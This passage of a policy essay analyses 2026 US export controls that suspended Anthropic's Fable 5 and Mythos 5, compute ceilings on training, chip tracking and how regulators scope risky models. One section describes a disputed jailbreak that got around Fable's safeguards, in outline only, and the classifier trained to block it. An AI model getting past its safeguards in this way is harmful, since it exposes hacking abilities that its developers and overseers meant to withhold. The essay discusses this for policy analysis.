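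The letter cited a rule that concerns military intelligence users from a specific set of countries, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, but the letter covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

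It is also unclear whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a user of a hosted model receives the model's answers, not its weights. Mayer Brown reports that advisory opinions from the department in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to software as outside the rules. A bill in Congress would give the department power over such access, which suggests that it lacks this power now.

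The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the department could also argue that answers useful for building a cyberweapon might themselves be controlled technology. That would support a restriction on dangerous answers more easily than one on all use. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

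### The disputed jailbreak

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious it was.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, he claimed that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as a narrow technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could also find.

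On 30 June, Anthropic said that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. The company reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

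The company that ran these tests had an interest in the results, and Sacks was defending the administration, but both accounts could still be partly right. A jailbreak that exposes only routine abilities in one demonstration may also work for more harmful requests. Since the safeguards were the main difference between Fable and Mythos, a broad enough jailbreak would have given the public something close to Mythos. Anthropic says that this technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities and that no tester had found a jailbreak that exposed them broadly.

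Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, although they do review licence applications that way, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model. Fable stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted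 the remaining controls on 30 June.

| Period in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This order makes sense if the danger depends on the users as well as the model, because the government knew who the Mythos users were.

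Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Lutnick's letter, as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company also promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. These commitments extend beyond the two models named in the restrictions. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

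### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

The letter came ten days after President Trump's executive order on covered frontier models. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process, so it wasn't due until August. Fable had already gone through something similar. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release.

The executive order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing covers only the section that sets up this process. As worded, it prevents officials from using that section to create a licence, but it doesn't remove the powers that Congress gave the Commerce Department in an earlier law. The letter therefore probably didn't violate the order, though it imposed something much like a compulsory licence on one company.

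A restriction on one company's models can affect what its competitors release. A congressman later asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to take part voluntarily, and Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners on 26 June, at the government's request and without any reported letter.

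### A narrow text with a broad effect

The letter covered two models and applied only to foreign nationals, so American citizens could legally keep using both. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone within hours.

A company can use an internet connection to estimate a user's location, but not to determine their citizenship. ISACA, an association of IT professionals, therefore notes in *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* that a geographic limit is technically easier to apply than one based on citizenship. Many requests also come through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes how a sales platform or coding tool may send requests on behalf of employees of several nationalities. Anthropic would see only the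 business customer.

Suppose a model has 100 users: 60 foreigners living abroad, 5 foreigners living in the United States and 35 Americans at home. A rule based on location blocks the 60 people abroad. A rule based on nationality should block 65, but if the company can't tell the groups apart, covering the 5 foreigners in the United States means blocking the 35 Americans too.

In practice, a restriction covers the smallest group that includes everyone the text names and that the company can separate from its other users. A drafter who wants a narrow effect therefore has to know what the company can check. The letter of 26 June did better because it listed organisations, and a company knows which organisations are its customers. More notice might also have helped by giving Anthropic time to verify identities, although a jailbreak would have stayed usable in the meantime.

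The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where goods pass through a physical chokepoint. A hosted model does have one, because every request passes through servers that the company controls. Controlling the servers let Anthropic stop all access within hours, but not identify who was sending the requests.

### Comparable models stayed available

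Whether the shutdown prevented much harm depends on which other models people could use. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

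If officials were worried about the abilities in that report, the marginal risk was close to zero by Anthropic's account, so blocking Fable prevented almost no harm. If they feared that a better jailbreak would unlock the abilities of Mythos, the substitutes mattered much less, because Anthropic claims that Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. The benefit of the block then depends on how likely such a jailbreak was during the 18 days, which the public accounts don't establish.

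The losses are easier to see. Organisations that used Mythos to defend their systems lost access to it for at least two weeks, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions. Foreign customers also learned that the government could cut them off without warning. A Lawfare article reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and argues that the lost trust will be hard to repair.

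### The case for and against naming a model

An order against a named model takes effect quickly. The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and both models were offline by midnight. Officials didn't have to find a definition that covered these two models and left out every harmless one, which has been difficult with each of the general tests. The order is clear about which models it covers, and officials can withdraw it quickly if they were wrong, while a legislature may take years to repeal a bad threshold.

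Naming a model lets officials avoid explaining what made it dangerous. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by one standard. Other developers need the answers to know whether their own models might be restricted next. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, nearly all new releases from leading companies would stop.

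The lack of a standard also leaves room for favouritism, and people had reason to suspect it here. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. This doesn't prove that the letter was a punishment, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. However, OpenAI could still give its new model to approved partners, while Anthropic had to withdraw two models from everyone.

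A published standard would not have to be slow. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could add the technical features that worry it to an existing temporary category of the export list, where every developer could see them. The department would again face the difficulty of defining a class, but developers could check their models against the listed features before release. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the bluntness of the June response on the lack of both a trusted way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies. If the only problem was the technique in Amazon's report, a proportionate remedy might have been an order to block that technique by a deadline while Fable stayed online.

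## The case for broad restrictions, and the difficulty of enforcing them

Anthropic could take Fable offline in one evening because the model ran on servers the company controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter of 12 June would have come too late, since nobody can make every holder of a copy delete it. For this reason, people who favour broad restrictions would accept limits on many harmless models to keep a single dangerous one from being published.

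### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If a rule fails to cover a dangerous hosted model, the harm lasts until someone notices and the company switches the model off, whereas the harm from an open-weight model lasts for as long as criminals find it useful. Suppose a missed model causes 10 units of expected harm a month. If officials take three months to notice a hosted model and have it withdrawn, it causes 30 units of harm. An open-weight model that stays useful to criminals for five years causes 600.

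Withholding a harmless model by mistake is easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one. A developer who has kept harmless weights private for a year can still publish them, though users will have lost a year's use of the model.

A narrow rule also has to catch every dangerous model, because criminals may need only one. If the rule has a 99% chance of catching each dangerous model, the chance that at least one out of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Built-in safeguards are a poor backup. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 showing that people can remove them from open-weight models quickly and easily.

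The argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. Software makers patch flaws, so a model that is good at hacking today may be much less useful against well-maintained systems in two years. Biological risks are harder to defend against. In a statement that Anthropic published in late July 2026, Dario Amodei worried that capable models might quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. He presented this as a concern that tests would have to settle.

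Restrictions can do lasting harm too, because a developer who moves abroad may not come back. The fact that nobody can recall released weights is at least as good a reason for careful testing before release as it is for a ban. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations, accepts that releases are permanent but proposes tiers, with a model's assessed risk determining how openly its developer may release it. The permanence of releases justifies a broad ban only if tests can't distinguish the dangerous models from the rest.

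### When danger comes from general ability

One argument for broad restrictions is that dangerous abilities may be part of general ability. Finding a flaw in a large program, for example, takes much the same skill as fixing it. OpenAI can withhold advanced hacking from most Astra users because it runs the model, but a developer who can't remove that ability from an open-weight model has to withhold the weights. If dangerous abilities in biology, deception and areas nobody has listed yet are also part of general ability, a list of restricted classes will be out of date whenever a stronger general model appears. A limit on general ability would cover these dangers even if nobody had identified them yet.

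Narrow restrictions could also work for open-weight models if developers could leave out a dangerous module and users couldn't cheaply train it back in. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which may make open-weight models safer. However, filtered biological models regained some of the missing ability after further training, which is not encouraging.

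Image generators and biological design tools can be dangerous without being generally capable, so a limit on general ability does not cover them.

Limits on publishing weights also do nothing about models that their developers never release. Amodei is mainly concerned that an authoritarian government might train a model stronger than any American one and give it only to its army and security services. A limit on training could address this danger, but only if it bound other states.

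### Ceilings on training

Several groups have proposed treaties that would ban training above a certain amount of compute. Compute is a crude measure, but that is partly an advantage in an agreement between rivals, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without seeing the model. A treaty based on hacking tests would require each state to let its rivals examine its best systems. It would also be easier to cheat on, since a state could train its model to fail the tests, while secretly breaking a compute limit would require hiding a building full of chips.

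*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals. Four of them, all from 2025, would ban training runs above a set number of operations. The limit is 10^24 in Scher et al., 10^25 in Al Ramiah et al., and 10^27 in both Aguirre and Miotti et al. Aguirre and Miotti et al. would also require a licence for runs between 10^25 operations and their limit, and Scher et al. would monitor runs between 10^22 and theirs.

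The ceiling of 10^24 is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. It would stop developers from training another Falcon 180B or Evo 2, and a model like GPT-4 would far exceed it. Llama 2 70B would fall just under it. At Heim and Koessler's price, a training run at this ceiling costs about $700,000 in computing, so the ban would affect universities and small firms as well as the leading laboratories.

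But even this ceiling, the strictest limit on general training, would not have stopped Stable Diffusion 1.5, NTIA's example of a missed risk. Training the model took at most 1.7 × 10^23 operations, so the proposal by Scher and colleagues would probably have required only monitoring.

Scher and colleagues also propose a ceiling of 10^23 operations on *post-training*, the further training that refines a finished model. This should prevent developers from making up for limited initial training with a huge amount of post-training. It would hardly affect distillation, since fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 1/2,000 of that many operations.

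Better algorithms would let developers train more capable models without exceeding this ceiling, as with any fixed compute threshold. A government that wants a permanent limit on capabilities therefore has to keep lowering the ceiling or also restrict research into better algorithms.

### Finding hidden computers

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a ceiling into three tasks. Inspectors have to keep the chips they know about from doing forbidden work, keep newly made chips from disappearing, and find chips already hidden.

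The first two look feasible. Inspectors could require owners to move AI chips into monitored buildings. They could then check the work with cameras, power meters and repeat runs, and cut the electricity if doubts remain. New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one firm makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

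Finding hidden chips is harder, especially as the ceiling falls. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can spot. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but none of the four below that level.

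The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each proposed ceiling if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A state would need about 79,000 chips running all the time to break the highest ceiling within a year, and that many chips are difficult to hide. It could break the lowest ceiling in a month with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building. This explains why Scher and colleagues want to monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. So the claim that broad rules are easier to verify is right for high ceilings but doubtful for low ones, which cover more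 dangerous models.

These limits could be too high or too low. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that after a serious effort to trace the owners of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, about a million would remain unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips would be enough for a thousand sites of 1,000 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how other states would respond to a violation, which may be the hardest part of enforcement.

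### The policymaking runway

NTIA hoped to avoid blanket limits by using the "policymaking runway", the delay before an ability seen in closed models appears in open ones. If a closed model is found to be able to help a novice obtain a weapon, officials can use that time to test the finding, decide on a response and bring a rule into force.

In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) expected that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI put the overall gap at about four months in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's July estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking. According to Uren, the institute compared open-weight models released in mid-April with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, and the result depended on the measure used.

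Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model yet released, and that it narrowly beat Claude Fable 5 on Frontend Code Arena, a coding leaderboard. Anthropic had released Fable on 9 June, 48 days before Kimi K3's weights were published. On a broader index, Kimi K3 still ranked behind Fable and two configurations of GPT-5.6, according to Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (2026), and Moonshot itself said that the model trailed the best closed ones. The gap between open and closed models can therefore be much shorter for a particular skill than it is on average, and the gap that matters is the one for dangerous skills.

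The gap also grows between releases. Suppose open developers publish a model every six months, each one matching closed models from four months earlier. Just before the next release, the best open model is ten months behind. If they published once a year, the gap would reach sixteen months.

A government that starts drafting a rule only when a closed model reveals a danger will usually finish after comparable open models have arrived. The EU's bans on undressing tools took effect about a year after the Commission proposed the package that came to include them. President Trump's June order gave officials 60 days just to design a voluntary process. These delays are a good argument for putting a rule, or the power to make one, in place early, though a narrow power with a trigger set in advance could also be ready in time.

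Officials sometimes have no time to prepare before a model's weights become public. Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights when it released the model, so officials had no earlier closed version to learn from.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The success of Kimi K3 revived plans in Washington to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Officials had been discussing such restrictions since 2025, according to an Axios report summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*. One idea was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Another was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any problems. The Commerce Department also drafted supply-chain rules in 2025, but the administration dropped them because some officials feared they would slow innovation.

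In late July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that officials considered barring US cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked against such restrictions.

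OpenAI was nevertheless one of the nearly 150 companies that had signed the July letter defending open weights by the end of the month. Signing the letter does not strictly contradict the lobbying, since a company can oppose limits on open models in general and still want limits on Chinese ones.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, and Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie proposal on regulating developers and now works for OpenAI, also doubted that it could. Ball has argued against open weights more generally, in remarks quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). He calls open models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in the most advanced models, and he expects a world that relies on them to end with the state providing AI. The article replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and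 it favors a mix of open and closed models. Neither claim concerns safety, and if open models do slow progress at the frontier, people who fear that progress might count the slowdown as a benefit.

Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He added that the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* objects that these remedies favour whoever already owns the compute. They do, but his argument that a ban on business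 use would not stop misuse is still sound.

"Chinese open-weight models" is also a poor class for preventing misuse, because it covers a harmless translation model from Shanghai and leaves out an equally downloadable hacking model from California. The class makes more sense if officials are worried about hidden backdoors or want to punish distillation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that open models should not be exempt from the duty to reduce risk that other models would have.

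The Decoder reports that the administration backed off after the industry protested and turned to making American models more competitive. By then, China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models, with options as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a later CNAS analysis, treats China's October draft as a sign of a possible shift away from open weights, even though the draft would license new open releases automatically.

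### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The United States had already tried to control the export of model weights. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule that created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models. Foreign buyers needed a licence to receive these weights but could download any published model without one, so the rule did not cover the models that were easiest to obtain.

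The exemption had some logic. If closed models are ahead by four months, controlling them keeps the most capable weights out of rivals' hands for about that long. But the exemption also made it easier to publish weights to the whole world than to send them to one foreign customer, as China's later draft would.

Even without the exemption, the rule would not have covered Kimi K3, because the compute threshold was 10^26 and ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above that amount. A Chinese company publishing its own model from Beijing also doesn't need an American export licence in practice, whatever the threshold. The American government began to withdraw the rule in May 2025, so there is little evidence of how well it would have protected closed weights.

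### Foreign releases and remaining points of control

If the United States restricted only its own open models, users could switch to foreign ones. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. After the June order against Anthropic, Saif Khan, a former official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". However, NTIA's *Geopolitical considerations* reports that leading laboratories had built models of similar ability on Llama 2's design, and warns that such releases could undercut American chip controls. A restriction might therefore slow foreign developers a little, though less than it once would have, because the strongest open models now come from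 China.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". Hosting sites are the most obvious chokepoint. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which takes a little over six hours to download at one gigabit per second. Removing the model from a site a day after its release would therefore be too late to stop determined users, who could pass copies on through file-sharing networks. Removal would still deter people who don't know where else to look.

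Cloud companies have more control over very large models. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few criminals own such equipment, so most would have to rent it from cloud companies, which can check their customers and watch for abuse. Truth on the Market similarly argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. But overly strict rules may push customers to less careful hosts. Ball warned about this in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, predicting that officials would create just enough legal risk to frighten regulated businesses without driving the big cloud companies away.

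Smaller models escape even this control. The Atlantic Council describes more than thirty laptops, due to go on sale in autumn 2026, that can run models of about 120 billion parameters without any cloud service. Distillation can give models of that size some of a larger model's abilities.

The remaining option is to restrict the chips on which developers train new models. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. In guidance on 1 December, the Commerce Department told some operators to obtain permission by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). This restriction is broad because it affects every large model these companies might train on the rented chips, whether or not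 the model is dangerous. It also applies before training, when there are no weights to publish.

Early signs suggest that restricting Chinese developers' access to overseas computing could slow their model releases. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites people familiar with the companies who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Kimi K4 may not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is reportedly late too, though partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. The sources are anonymous, and both companies might have reasons to exaggerate or hide delays.

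The companies are already looking for ways around the rule. Moonshot has tried to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the American rule will be much less effective.

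### When breadth is the better choice

The invented comparison of a broad rule with a narrow one can be put more generally. Let *m* be the number of dangerous models that only the broad rule covers, *H* the harm from each, *s* the share of that harm a restriction can prevent, and *b* the extra benefits the broad rule gives up. Breadth is the better choice when:

*s × m × H > b*

In that comparison, *m* was 2, *b* was 180 and *s* was a half, so the broad rule was better when *H* exceeded 180. If the United States acted alone and foreign developers soon published similar models, so that only 5% of the harm was preventable, the threshold would rise to 1,800. If the United States and China applied the same rule and could prevent 80% of the harm, it would fall to about 113. Someone who fears a pandemic might support the broad rule in either case, but if the main suppliers agree on it, people who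 fear much less harm could also reasonably support it.

The share of harm a restriction can prevent also depends on timing. A rule that takes effect after a model is published prevents little, so broad restrictions make most sense when officials don't have time to identify the dangerous models one by one before publication. For a ceiling on training, the share also depends on whether inspectors can detect violations, which favours a ceiling high enough that violators would need a site too large to hide.

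If tests can identify nearly all dangerous models before release, *m* is close to zero and the narrow rule is better, however large the harm. If dangers come with general ability and tests keep missing them, *m* is large and the case for a broad rule is stronger.

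## Combining tests and revising them

Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would cost too much, given that Hugging Face hosts more than 150,000 derivatives of the Qwen family alone. Many proposals therefore use two stages. An easily obtained measure, usually training compute, selects which models to test for specific dangers, and only the test results trigger limits.

### What a filter saves

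Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 newsletter article, defends this design against critics who want regulators to measure danger directly. Without a filter, developers would have to run thousands of slow, expensive evaluations on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and many startups couldn't afford them. The article concedes that testing everything might catch some dangerous models that a compute filter misses. Bommasani and colleagues also think compute works best as an initial filter and advise against using it alone.

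The invented example of 200 models, 5 of them dangerous, illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose a test costs half a unit and is always right, and a restriction again prevents half of the harm H from each dangerous model. Testing all 200 models costs 100 units, and restricting the 5 dangerous ones loses another 5 units of benefits. If a filter selects 20 models, 3 of them dangerous, testing costs 10 units and the restrictions lose 3 units of benefits.

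*net value of testing everything = 2.5H − 105*

*net value with the filter = 1.5H − 13*

The filter is the better choice when H is below 92. Above 92, the preventable harm from the two dangerous models it misses outweighs the benefit of running fewer tests.

Better tests can't fix this weakness, because nobody tests a model that the filter misses. This filter selects 60% of the dangerous models, so the system can't catch more than 60%. If the tests catch only 80% of the dangerous models the filter selects, the total falls to 48%.

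Officials could also test a random sample of the models below the line. Testing 18 of the 180 unselected models would cost 9 units and have a 10% chance of including any given dangerous one. That is no more efficient than testing all 180, so officials need clues about where to look, such as a complaint or evidence that a developer distilled the model from a dangerous one. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

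Transformer's article suggests setting the threshold just above the current generation of models, testing the next generation, and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous. This is sensible until a test finds a dangerous ability. The threshold then has to stay where it is or fall, because smaller models will later gain the same ability with less compute. The article deliberately does not address that problem.

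### Requiring either test or both

A law that uses two tests can cover models that meet either one, or only those that meet both. Suppose each test catches 70% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones, and the tests' errors are independent.

Under an "either" rule, a dangerous model escapes coverage only if both tests miss it. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so the rule catches 91% of dangerous models. A harmless model avoids coverage only if neither test flags it. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the rule flags 19% of harmless models. A "both" rule catches 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the dangerous models and flags 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the harmless ones. With 195 harmless models, the "either" rule would flag about 37 and the "both" rule about 2.

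A two-stage design is a "both" rule, because it restricts a model only if the filter selects it and a test then finds it dangerous. The first stage can itself use an "either" rule, with two filters that can each send a model for testing. If the danger test has the same error rates, this system catches 0.91 × 0.7, or about 64%, of dangerous models and restricts 0.19 × 0.1, or 1.9%, of harmless ones. Compared with a single filter, it catches 15 percentage points more of the dangerous models and restricts about one more harmless model in every hundred, but nearly twice as many harmless models need testing. An "either" rule therefore suits a light duty such as testing, and a "both" rule suits a heavy one such as a ban on release.

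Existing laws and proposals differ in how they combine tests. Executive Order 14110 defined a dual-use foundation model as one that met all of several conditions, while China's draft covers a large model that meets any one of three. According to Transformer, versions of California's SB 1047 required evaluations of models above a compute limit, above a cost limit, or with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute limit. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge", particularly the similar-capabilities test, but that test is the one that could have covered distilled models.

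The 91% figure is too high for most real pairs of tests, because the two tests tend to miss the same models. If both miss the same 20% of dangerous models, the "either" rule catches 80%. If both miss the same 30%, adding the second test catches no more dangerous models and may flag more harmless ones. Small models usually take less compute to train, so a parameter limit tends to miss the same models as a compute limit and adds little to it.

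Two tests work better together when they measure different things. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommend combining a compute filter with capability evaluations, which track risk more closely than compute does. They submitted these comments to the working group in a personal capacity, and the Institute for Law & AI published them.

### Seven models under six rules

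The table shows how six scoping rules apply to seven models. "Probably" marks an estimate. The last column uses the UK's test for tools made to create child abuse imagery.

| Model | Tens of billions of parameters | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP on mainly biological data | World top ten | Made for abuse imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably | Probably | Probably | No | Yes | No |
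| Kimi K3 | Yes | Unknown | Probably not | No | Yes, for coding in July 2026 | No |
| Llama 3 405B | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No | Probably not now | No |
| Llama 3 8B | No | No | No | No | Probably not | No |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B model | No | Probably not | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No | No | No | No | Probably not | Not as released |
| Evo 2, largest version | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not in general rankings | No |

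The compute entries for Astra are guesses. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations in February 2025, so Astra, a leading model released 19 months later, probably has too. Kimi K3 could be above or below 10^25, since ChinaTalk's highest estimate for any Chinese model was about 2 × 10^25. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. By the usual formula, DeepSeek's distilled model would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25.

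The threshold of 10^26 operations in the American state laws probably covers only Astra, the one closed model in the table. It leaves out all six models that people can download. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 adds Llama 3 405B and perhaps Kimi K3, but still leaves out the biological model and the image generator.

The parameter rule covers Evo 2 only because its largest version has 40 billion parameters, and it misses abuse imagery and small distilled models. The biological rule covers Evo 2 for a better reason but doesn't address hacking. A top-ten rule covers Astra and Kimi K3 but probably no longer covers Llama 3 405B, which is no safer than when Meta released it. The purpose rule covers none of the seven as released, though it would cover a version of Stable Diffusion specialised for abuse.

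Even a law that covered any model meeting at least one of the six rules would leave out Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek's distilled model. Leaving these two out is probably right, because skill at school mathematics is not dangerous. But a model of the same size distilled for hacking could have the same entries in the table as DeepSeek's. A danger test could tell the two distilled models apart, but none of the six rules would select either one for testing.

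### The EU's power to add a model

A government can reduce this problem by giving officials the power to cover individual models that fall below the threshold. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. One marker of wide reach is having 10,000 registered business users. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), only one of the criteria concerns compute. The Commission advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

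This power is narrower than the list suggests. The Commission has to find that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. A small model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else might not qualify.

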